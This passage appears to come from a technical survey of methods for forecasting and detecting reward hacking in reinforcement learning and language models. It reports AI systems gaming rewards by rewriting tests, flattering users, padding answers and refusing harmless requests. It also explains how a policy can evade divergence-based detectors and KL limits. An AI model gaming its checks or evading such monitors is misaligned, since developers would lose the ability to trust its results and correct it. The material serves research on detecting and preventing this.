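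The method failed because the altered model began by reasoning about exploits, while most hacks early in training came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At step 15, 62.5 per cent of the hacks had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7 per cent at step 44. The altered model's passages therefore missed the most likely route to a hack. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage, meaning that the altered model gives too little probability to some of the ways the rare event can happen.

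The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to predict which of 16 cases would exceed a hack rate of 10 per cent, and by about step 14 the slope separated those that did from those that didn't perfectly (an AUROC of 100 per cent). But eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10 per cent came from training without any exploits, and these are easy to tell apart from the six that exceeded it. The other two came from the model that was learning to hack, and a random ranking would rank both below all six one time in 28.

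Other researchers have proposed ways around the coverage problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and use its internal representations to move the sampling budget towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the chance of a bad answer grows from the riskiest 1 per cent of prompts to the riskiest 0.1 per cent, and extends the trend. With 900 samples, its forecasts for 90,000 samples were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases of misuse. However, it forecasts the behaviour of a finished model across many users, not how that behaviour changes during training.

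A tenfold error in estimating a hack's starting frequency matters less if the hack is common than if it is rare. For a hack that spreads as fast as the secret words did, starting at a tenth of the frequency delays the halfway point by about ten steps. If the hack is too rare to appear in most batches, a tenfold difference can determine whether a run ever samples it.

### Forecasting from the reward curve

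Reward is the one quantity that every developer already records, and Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive a formula for how it should change. They treat the gap between the current reward and its final level like the displacement of a weight on a damped spring. The optimiser's momentum acts as the weight's inertia, and the pull back towards the original policy helps to set the stiffness. In the case they fit to data, the reward at step $t$ is

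$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ the final level and $\omega$ the speed of approach. The curve starts flat, is steepest at step $1/\omega$ and then levels off.

The formula explained at least 91 per cent of the variation in training reward for three models on school mathematics problems. But the researchers fitted its three constants to completed reward curves, so this was not a forecast. The tasks also had no planted loophole. They test for reward hacking by checking whether reward rises more slowly on held-out problems than on training problems. Both rewards depend on whether the final answer matches the correct one, so a gap is more likely to show poor generalisation than an exploit.

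The formula also leaves out the chance events that decide when a rare hack takes hold. It predicts that the number of answers per problem affects the noise in the reward but not its average path, and the training curves roughly matched this. Deng and colleagues found that more answers per problem can bring hacking on earlier. Both can be true because a rare hack turns up sooner in larger batches, even if honest learning proceeds at the same pace. A hack that occurs in 0.05 per cent of answers appears in about 12 per cent of batches of 256 answers and 40 per cent of batches of 1,024.

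Moya and colleagues prove a broader limit on forecasts of this kind. Suppose every answer the checker accepts is correct in one world, while some are hacks in another. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both worlds, training produces the same answers, rewards and weight updates with the same probabilities, so no procedure that uses only the record of training can tell the two worlds apart, however long the run. The proof assumes that the procedure has no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. SimHack avoids the limit by labeling hacks with a full test suite, and the PRIME score avoids it by using programs already known to fail such a suite.

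## Detecting gaming by comparison with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues proposed judging an unfamiliar policy against a trusted one, and built a benchmark for this called Polynomaly. A detector can run both policies and must label the unfamiliar one as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

Pan and colleagues' baseline detectors all follow the same steps:

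1. Run the suspect policy and record the states it reaches.
2. At each state, look up the probabilities that the suspect and the trusted policy give to each action.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances into one score for the whole run.

In the second step, the detector queries the trusted policy in situations that policy would not have reached by itself. In the highway merge, the suspect policy may leave the car parked on the slip road for minutes. The trusted policy would still choose to accelerate and merge, so the two disagree throughout the wait. Running the trusted policy instead would have recorded only the few seconds before it merged.

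The detectors use two measures of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M)$$

The Hellinger score, as Pan and colleagues define it, is

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake. In some state the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the suspect policy gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The average distribution is (0.45, 0.2, 0.35). The KL divergence from this average is 0.184 nats for the trusted policy and 0.161 for the suspect. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two, about 0.17 nats out of a maximum of 0.69. For the Hellinger score, the squared differences between the square roots of the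 probabilities are 0.152, 0 and 0.210, and half their sum is about 0.18, out of a maximum of 1.

Textbooks usually define the Hellinger distance as the square root of this score, which here is 0.43. Taking the square root can change which policy looks more suspect on average. A policy that scores 0.5 in one state and 0 in another has a higher mean score than one that scores 0.2 in both, but a lower mean square root.

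Two of the three detectors average a distance from the trusted policy over the run, one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the other the Hellinger score. The third uses the range of the Hellinger score, its highest value minus its lowest. In a run of 100 states, a policy with a Hellinger score of 0.18 in five states and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.009 and a range of 0.18. A policy with a score of 0.02 in every state has a mean of 0.02 and a range of zero. The mean is therefore more sensitive to small differences that persist throughout the run, and the range to large differences in a few states.

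### Results on a very small benchmark

The table gives each detector's AUROC on the five tasks, in per cent.

| Task | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighted proxy | 81 | 81 | 76 |
| Highway merge, speed recorded only near the merge | 75 | 75 | 57 |
| Highway merge, average speed in place of commute time | 53 | 55 | 71 |
| Narrowing highway, misweighted proxy | 89 | 89 | 74 |
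| Epidemic, no political cost | 45 | 60 | 88 |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The range-based detector did best on the two tasks where the average-based detectors did worst, but it did worst on the other three. A developer would therefore need to know what kind of gaming to expect before choosing a detector.

The benchmark is too small to support finer comparisons because each task has only 10 to 23 policies. In the first task, seven of the ten policies are problematic, which gives 21 pairs of a problematic policy and an acceptable one. An AUROC of 81 per cent means the detector ordered 17 of these pairs correctly, and a random ranking would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time.

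Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A rule that flags every policy in the first task gets seven hits, three false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 14/17, or 0.824. All three detectors also reached 0.824 at their best thresholds, so none of them improved on this rule's F1.

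One author labelled the policies, so there is no estimate of how often two people would disagree. The epidemic labels are especially disputable because they depend on how heavily the true reward weights political cost. The policies come from experiments in which larger networks gamed the proxy more often. If larger networks also tend to act less like the trusted policy for unrelated reasons, a detector could score well by detecting network size rather than gaming.

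Problematic policies would probably be rarer in practice than in the first task, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of gaming policies and wrongly flags 25 per cent of honest ones. Its alarms are correct 88 per cent of the time if 70 per cent of policies game the reward, but only 14 per cent of the time if 5 per cent do.

Later researchers have used the simulators more than the detection task. Laidlaw et al., Hatgis-Kessell et al. and Liu et al. used the simulators to test ways of training a policy safely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) proposes several detectors, but two of them compare the proxy with the true reward, which Polynomaly assumes is unavailable. Another looks for odd patterns in the reward record, such as sudden jumps, with a setting that assumes a tenth of cases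 are anomalous.

### Why a better policy also raises the alarm

The detectors in Polynomaly measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, but a policy can differ because it is better. The trusted policy is only meant to be acceptable, so other policies can improve on it. In the traffic simulator, for example, agents trained on the true reward did much better than the policy based on human driving by driving differently.

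The three-option agent shows that distance from the trusted policy is not enough to identify gaming. Suppose the trusted policy picks A, B and C equally often, for a true score of 0.40. One new policy picks B, the good option, 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. Another picks C, the hack, 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. Their true scores are 0.91 and 0.23, but both have a Hellinger score of 0.19 and identical Jensen–Shannon divergences, so any threshold on either measure that flags the second policy also flags the first.

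Moya and colleagues proved a limit on detection, under which training runs the same way in a world where every accepted answer is correct and in one where some are wrong. The trained policy is therefore equally far from its starting point in both worlds. If the starting policy is the trusted one, the alarm sounds equally often whether the policy has improved or learned to cheat. Knowing that cheating has occurred does not solve the problem either, because for any monitor and any accepted answer, there is a world with hacks in which the monitor mislabels that answer at least half the time.

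People's checks on the trusted policy rule out some of these worlds, but mainly for behaviour the trusted policy already shows, which includes neither new ways of gaming the reward nor new skills.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a forum post, reports the same problem in a small experiment with a language model. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to play Wordle with a fixed list of 156 words, which made the probability of every guess exact. Each logged game from an honest reference policy was given a weight equal to its probability under a new policy divided by its probability under the honest one. If the two policies play alike, the weights are nearly equal and most games carry information about the new policy, but if they play very differently, a few games carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, as a share of the logged games, falls from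 1 for identical policies to almost 0 for very different ones.

Every confirmed hacker the author tested had an effective sample size of 0.00, but the best honest improver's was 0.03, also too low to pass the author's reliability threshold. The author compared six diagnostics against a harmless policy with equally uneven weights, and none was specific to hacking.

Another measure looked more promising. It is the share of a policy's guesses to which the honest policy gives its lowest probability for any word. This share was at most 5 per cent for the harmless policies, 12 per cent for a policy that was simply bad, and 15 to 16 per cent for the hackers. The gap between the bad policy and the hackers is small, and the measure was not tested on a hacker that uses familiar guesses or an honest player with unusual tastes.

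The results come from a single random seed. Seven attempts to produce hacking with GRPO failed, so the author trained the model to imitate a scripted cheat instead. A policy that learned to cheat by itself might stay closer to its starting point and be harder to detect. A simple success rate is not enough to detect hacking. The strongest hacker solved 64.5 per cent of games, up from 53 per cent for the model it started from, but its score on a measure that also rewards solving quickly fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

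### Comparing the situations that policies reach

A detector that compares actions can also miss gaming that builds up through small choices. Suppose an agent may make an irreversible mistake at each step, after which the trusted and suspect policies act alike. Before then, the trusted policy makes the mistake 0.1 per cent of the time and the suspect 1 per cent. The Hellinger score is about 0.002 in every state before the mistake and zero afterwards, so the detector finds almost no difference. Yet after 100 steps, the trusted policy has made the mistake in 10 per cent of runs and the suspect in 63 per cent.

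Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the insulin simulator, where slightly smaller doses led to very different glucose levels. They prove that the same weakness affects any penalty that increases with the average distance between two policies' choices of action, as measured by any f-divergence (a broad family of distance measures). For any such penalty, and any correlation between proxy and true reward short of perfect, they construct an environment where some policy gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty but earns less true reward than the base policy. Both of Polynomaly's distances are f-divergences, so no fixed penalty based on either can rule out gaming in every environment.

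Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. In the example, the suspect spends about 37 per cent of the 100 steps in the aftermath of the mistake, and the trusted policy about 5 per cent. The researchers cannot count these frequencies in a large environment, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell which policy a given state-action pair came from. If a pair is twenty times more common under the suspect, an ideal discriminator gives odds of 20 to 1 that it came from the suspect. The logarithm of the odds, $d$, therefore estimates the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies, and averaging $e^{d} - 1$ over the pairs the suspect visits estimates the chi-squared divergence.

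The researchers then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Let $g$ and $G$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then

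$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, and the second is a deduction for moving away from the base policy. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, so the deduction is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. If the proxy has risen by 0.45 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.05/0.6, or about 0.08. If the proxy has risen by only 0.3, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have gone up or down.

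This gives a test based on both proxy gain and divergence from the trusted policy. A policy passes if its proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the divergence. The largest possible gain at a given divergence is the square root of that divergence, so a policy must achieve more than 80 per cent of the maximum when the correlation $r$ is 0.6, and more than about 44 per cent when it is 0.9.

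The best guarantee available at a given distance grows with the correlation $r$, although the factor of $1/r$ might suggest the opposite. At a divergence of 0.25, it rises from 0.17 standard deviations at $r = 0.6$ to 0.31 at $r = 0.9$. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the bound decreases as $r$ rises, but their own lemma proves that it increases.

Liu and colleagues consider this guarantee weak when the relationship between the proxy and the true reward is as unfavourable as possible. They calculate the exact worst case over every true reward with the measured correlation. In the same notation, they find that $G$ is at least

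$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

In the first example above, this gives 0.096 instead of 0.083. The two bounds become positive at the same gain, so the same policies pass both tests. The second bound is an exact worst case, so if a policy fails by a margin, some true reward consistent with the evidence makes it worse than the base policy. That reward is lowest in the situations that the new policy visits more often than the proxy's value can justify.

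The test still raises false alarms. A policy that does anything the base policy never does will fail, even if the new behaviour is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where one policy improves on both rewards using only actions the base policy already takes, but no policy can pass. The developer must also know the correlation, which means measuring the true reward on some of the base policy's behaviour. This takes less work than measuring it for every new policy, and it is safer because people have already checked the base policy.

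Comparing with a reference policy also gives a more attainable definition of a good proxy. Skalse and colleagues require an unhackable proxy to rank every pair of policies correctly, so nearly every proxy is hackable by their definition. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply the same definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under their repaired reward. They prove that, under their assumptions, the repaired reward is not hackable for that pair.

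The two kinds of distance give clearly different results when Laidlaw and colleagues use them as penalties in training. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds at the best penalty strength, using chi-squared divergence in both cases.

| Simulator | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
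| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

In the epidemic and insulin simulators, the penalty on actions never improved on the base policy. But the researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

### KL divergence from the starting model

For a language model, the obvious trusted policy is the same model before reinforcement learning. Developers often already record the KL divergence from this earlier model because they penalise that divergence during training. In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, so distance from the earlier model ought to be a useful warning sign.

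Laidlaw and colleagues point out that comparing actions is the same as comparing situations for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and nothing the model writes affects the next prompt. The two comparisons differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

KL divergence is a poor alarm even in the simple case because a cheap trick changes it very little. Suppose training raises the share of answers with some feature from $p_0$ to $p$ and leaves everything else the same. The divergence is

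$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

If a model rewrites the tests in 1 per cent of answers before training and 90 per cent after it, this change adds 3.8 nats per answer to the divergence. The trick can add at most $\ln(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is its rate before training, or 4.6 nats here. A slight change of style can add more. If training shifts the probabilities by an average of 0.02 nats at each token, an answer of 300 tokens accumulates 6 nats. Averaged over those 300 tokens, the trick adds about 0.013 nats per token, which a developer would be unlikely to notice on a chart.

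The formula also gives the same 3.8 nats for a model that goes from solving 1 per cent of problems to solving 90 per cent. Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare behaviour. If the starting share is 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the KL divergence for a rise to 90 per cent about doubles, to 8.0 nats, while the chi-squared divergence increases from 80 to about 8,100. But chi-squared divergence increases just as much for a rare skill as for a rare trick, so it does not remove the ambiguity.

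In the chatbot experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the choice of divergence made little difference. The starting model scored 16.37, training with no penalty reduced that to 9.16, and the best penalties raised it to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. The KL result varied by 0.27 between seeds, about twice the gap between the KL and chi-squared scores.

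### Reconstructing the reward from the change in behaviour

How a model changes during training may be more useful for detecting gaming than how much it changes. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers what training rewarded from the difference between the starting model and the trained one. The method needs only samples from the two models, not the original reward or the training logs.

The method relies on the exponential formula for KL-penalised training, under which the log ratio of an answer's probability in the trained model to its probability in the original model equals the reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. To estimate this log ratio, the researchers collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original model for each prompt, then train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's score for each answer serves as the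 reconstructed reward.

They tested this by training Llama-2-7B on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 throughout. New policies trained on the reconstructed reward were hard to tell apart from the originals and won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

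Like a distance, the reconstructed reward can't distinguish gaming from real improvement. If the trained model flatters the user in 40 per cent of answers and the starting model in 2 per cent, flattery gets a reward of about $\ln 20 = 3.0$. Citing evidence gets the same reward if it has become more common by the same factor. Beigi and colleagues use labelled examples to separate the two. They break the reconstructed reward into thousands of small features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input using only a few features at a time. They then collect 100 to 500 known hacks and flag the features that add at least two standard deviations more reward on these than on ordinary answers. The hacking score is the sum of the flagged features' contributions.

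| Type of gaming | Proxy reward alone | Simple rule | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising against a flawed reward model | 72 | 58 | 91 |
| Padding answers | 68 | 79 | 88 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 71 | 63 | 86 |

The figures are AUROCs in per cent for telling hacked answers from others. The method flagged 22 features for padding, including restating the question and adding needless caveats, and 19 for excessive caution, such as stock refusals. These results are much better than Polynomaly's, but the task is easier because the detector classifies single answers and is given examples of the type of hack beforehand. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing such examples limits the method on unexpected hacks. It would also miss a hack that the starting model already used just as often, because the reconstructed reward reflects only changes between the two models.

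In the same experiments, the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one was only 0.0458, yet GPT-4 preferred the starting model's answers just 18.2 per cent of the time. A divergence of 0.0458 for whole answers could have moved that rate at most about 15 points from 50 per cent, so the figure must be an average over smaller units such as tokens. If the unit is a token, the divergence over a 200-token answer is about 9 nats. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore miss a large change in the model's behaviour.

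### Training a policy against the detector

If a developer adds a detector's score to the reward as a penalty, the detector becomes part of the proxy, and training will favor policies that satisfy it, whether or not they behave well. Each of Polynomaly's detectors can be evaded in an obvious way. A policy can keep its mean distance from the trusted policy low by departing from it only in the few states where cheating raises the reward most. It can keep the range of distances at zero by differing from the trusted policy by the same amount in every state.

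A policy can also hack its reward while staying within a limit on KL divergence. The table shows how frequent a hack can become, from a starting rate of 1 per cent, if the policy uses the whole limit to increase it.

| KL allowance per answer (nats) | Share of answers using the trick |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4.6 | 100% |

An optimiser will use the allowance on whatever earns the most proxy reward per nat. If a trick earns full reward and honest solutions are hard to find, it will choose the trick. In a related result, Moya and colleagues prove that no correction that uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts, such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers, because an answer that is a hack in one possible world may be correct in another.

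The penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use is harder to evade because they keep retraining the discriminator as the policy changes. If the discriminator were frozen, the policy could move to situations it was never trained on. Their guarantee still depends on the discriminator estimating the divergence accurately, which Liu and colleagues find is crucial for robustness. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly trains one policy to exploit the reward model and a separate auditor to catch it.

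A detector also becomes much less useful for catching gaming once developers train against it. If the penalty keeps every policy just below the threshold, the detector can no longer distinguish honest policies from gaming ones. Similarly, in Google's training run, suspicious words became rarer in the written reasoning while signs of hacking in the solutions increased. A developer who penalises one measure of distance therefore needs another signal that is never used in training.

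Moya and colleagues audit a sample of the answers that the checker accepts, label each as correct or not, and use the labels to steer training away from the errors. In their language model, the checker's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this. The correction works only while it is strong enough to outweigh the checker's pressure towards hacks. Distance from a trusted policy can still help by showing where to audit first, which is how the *Wordle testbed* used the logs.

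## Detecting gaming from inside the reward model and the policy

Hacks and improvements both raise the proxy reward and the distance from a trusted policy, so neither measure can separate the two. Researchers have also looked for signs of gaming in activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They have done this both in the reward model that scores an answer and in the policy that writes it.

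Looking inside the reward model is worthwhile because its final score discards information. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression of many human values into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compares 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all scored above 0.85 by a reward model. The genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89.

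### Outliers in a compressed reward model

An ordinary reward model is a language model whose last layer turns its activations into a score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a bottleneck before that last step. For each answer, the language model produces the mean and spread of a set of bell curves. The reward model draws one number from each curve, and a small network computes the score from those numbers alone. Training maximises

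$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each KL term is the divergence of that answer's bell curves from standard ones with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A curve that ignores the answer costs nothing. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 costs about 2.3 nats, so the model keeps it only if it helps enough in predicting people's preferences. The bottleneck should remove details that have nothing to do with preferences. It has less reason to remove a feature like length, which may go along with preferences in the training data without causing them.

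In tests with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. The gold score declined late in training with an ordinary reward model but kept rising with InfoRM.

InfoRM's bottleneck also helps detect overoptimisation. In its compressed space, most of the policy's answers that GPT-4 judged to be overoptimised lay far from any of the starting model's answers. In reward models without the bottleneck, this distance was only weakly linked to overoptimisation.

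The Cluster Separation Index, or CSI, turns this into one number. A standard algorithm, DBSCAN, groups the trained policy's answers into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$ of nearby points. For each cluster, the researchers find the centre $c_i$ and its distance to the nearest answer $s$ from the starting model. They weight each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add them up:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i| \, \min_{s} \lVert c_i - s \rVert$$

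Suppose 180 of 200 answers form a cluster whose centre is 0.1 from the nearest starting answer, and the other 20 form a cluster whose centre is 6 from the nearest starting answer. The CSI is $180 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 6 = 138$, and the 20 outliers account for 120 of it. Sampling twice as many answers would double the CSI, so values are comparable only between samples of the same size.

During training on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the CSI of a run with an ordinary reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. With InfoRM as the reward, it stayed much lower throughout. The jump looks like a phase transition, but DBSCAN may have sharpened it. The algorithm separates clusters using a fixed density threshold, so a group of outliers that grows one answer at a time can split off from the main cluster all at once.

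The link between outliers and bad answers depends on GPT-4's judgments. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 guidelines based on known symptoms, including excessive caution, straying from the user's request, and long repetitive text, so the evidence covers failures that people had already described. They also found that GPT-4's judgments of which model wrote better answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

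The formula can miss the kind of hack that spreads in the planted-loophole experiments, because it measures a cluster's distance to the nearest single answer from the starting model. If the starting model uses a trick in 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain it, and the cluster of hacks will then have a near neighbour. The trick could spread from 1 to 90 per cent of answers with little effect on the CSI. The index should work best for answers that the starting model never writes, but some of those will be improvements. Miao and colleagues also report that the index lags behind the training run and requires running the models on test prompts.

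### An auditor trained against a hacker

The February 2026 paper on adversarial auditing trains a classifier, the Auditor, on the activations of the reward model's second-to-last layer. The Auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine. To supply it with exploits, the researchers train a second policy, the Hacker, on the reward

$$R + \lambda \log A$$

with a KL penalty to keep its language plausible. The Hacker earns most from answers that score well and also look genuine to the Auditor. With $\lambda = 1$, it loses 0.1 points for an answer the Auditor considers 90 per cent likely to be genuine, and 2.3 points for one it considers 10 per cent likely.

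Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers need a way to choose which ones to label as exploits. For each prompt they have a preferred answer and a rejected one. They measure how far the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, as a multiple $G$ of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They also measure how closely the move from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer, in activation space, follows the move from the rejected to the preferred one. This is a cosine, $C$. The label depends on

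$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then $G = 2$. With $C = 0.9$, the Hacker's answer gets $S = 0.2$ and is probably better. With $C = 0.2$, it gets $S = 1.6$, because its extra reward came from moving in an unusual direction.

The Auditor reached an average AUROC of 82 per cent over three kinds of gaming: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), padding answers, and cheating on programming tests. When trained on randomly chosen exploits, it reached 58 per cent. On a test set built so that genuine answers moved in unusual directions and exploits in the usual one, its AUROC fell only to 79 per cent, so it was not relying on the cosine alone.

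The paper also reports better results for answers with high proxy scores, where the Auditor misjudged 4 to 7 per cent of one class and 5 to 9 per cent of the other. Error rates that low imply an AUROC of at least 85 per cent in all three settings, so they probably come from an easier set of answers than the 82 per cent figure.

In a second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward $R \times A^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81 per cent of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4 per cent. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

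| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

The Hacker's examples do not account for all of the improvement. Retraining the reward model on the same examples still left 32.3 per cent of programs gaming the tests.

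The three kinds of gaming also developed differently under ordinary training. With sycophancy, the proxy and true performance rose together for a long time before they separated. With padding, true performance peaked early and then declined. With programming, the proxy and true performance separated earliest and most abruptly. This pattern is consistent with reward models having many small errors and tests having a single loophole. The size of the collapse in programming is unclear. The paper describes true performance as falling below its starting level, but in its main results the ordinary policy solved 37.1 per cent of held-out problems, up from 31.6 per cent.

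### Reading the policy's activations

A reward model can also take the policy's activations as an input. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built such a model, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, after finding that the policy's deeper layers represent two answers more similarly when people give both the same verdict. R2M combines the reward model's own summary of an answer with the policy's last-layer activations, and gives the activations more weight as training goes on. Only the connecting layers and the scoring head keep learning, so the updates take little compute.

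R2M raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent, but it outputs only a score and does not flag gaming. It also learns from its own scores. At each step, it trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest in each group as if people had preferred the first to the second. If it overrates a trick, it will label an answer that uses the trick as the preferred answer and learn to overrate the trick more.

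A simpler signal from the policy needs no second network. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, add up the absolute values of the activations that enter the policy's last layer and subtract the same sum for the activations that leave it:

$$\Delta E = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert_1 - \lVert h_{\text{out}} \rVert_1$$

If the activations are (3, −2, 1) at the input and (1, −1, 0.5) at the output, the energy loss is $6 - 2.5 = 3.5$. An answer's energy loss is the average over its tokens.

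Energy loss rose steadily during reinforcement learning in every model tested, all of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. It rose more for answers that GPT-4 identified as hacks than for normal answers from the same trained model. Because it also rises for normal answers, a developer would need a threshold to detect hacks. A threshold from one model is unlikely to suit another, because energy loss depends on the size of a model's activations.

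The paper's theoretical explanation is weak. It proves that, under certain conditions, a larger energy loss lowers an upper bound on how much information an answer shares with its prompt, but the shared information itself need not fall. If an answer shares 2 nats with its prompt, the bound can drop from 10 nats to 5 without the answer becoming any less relevant.

The researchers also subtracted the change in energy loss from the reward. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to an ordinary policy's in 68 per cent of comparisons, preferred the ordinary policy's in 12 per cent, and judged the rest ties. The answers GPT-4 had flagged as hacks largely disappeared, but energy loss can no longer be used to detect hacking once it is part of the reward.

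### A direction for taking shortcuts

Energy loss reduces the activations to a single total. Another approach is to look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Wu and Tang, in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ in one concept but are otherwise as similar as possible. In one pair about a metric that counts closed support tickets, one speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything and the other plans to fix the problem. None of the pairs is about programming.

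To get the direction, they run both sentences of each pair through the model and record the activations at the last token, in layers 60 to 75 per cent of the way through the network. They then average the differences over 60 of the pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{60}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The score of any other text is the product $h \cdot d$. Suppose there are two activations per token and three pairs, with differences of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The direction is their average, (2, 1). A text with activations (3, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 2) scores 4, so the first contains more of the concept.

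In all 20 held-out pairs, the sentence with the concept scored higher. Directions extracted after reinforcement learning, with or without hacking, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction, so a developer could compute the direction once, before training.

They then scored the rollouts from their LeetCode experiment, in which the model can rewrite its own tests and hacking rebounds after an honest phase. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUROC of 97 per cent. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 51 to 57 per cent. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

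This is the best result of any signal here on a hack missing from its example sentences, which never mention tests or code. However, the hack is easy to recognise from the text alone, because the answer has to redefine the test function. The controls also don't rule out that the direction responds to test-writing in general. Honest programs that come with their own tests would be a harder comparison.

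Wu and Tang also used the direction as a penalty during training. For each answer they calculate $z$, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average of its group. If $z$ is positive, they multiply the reward by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)$$

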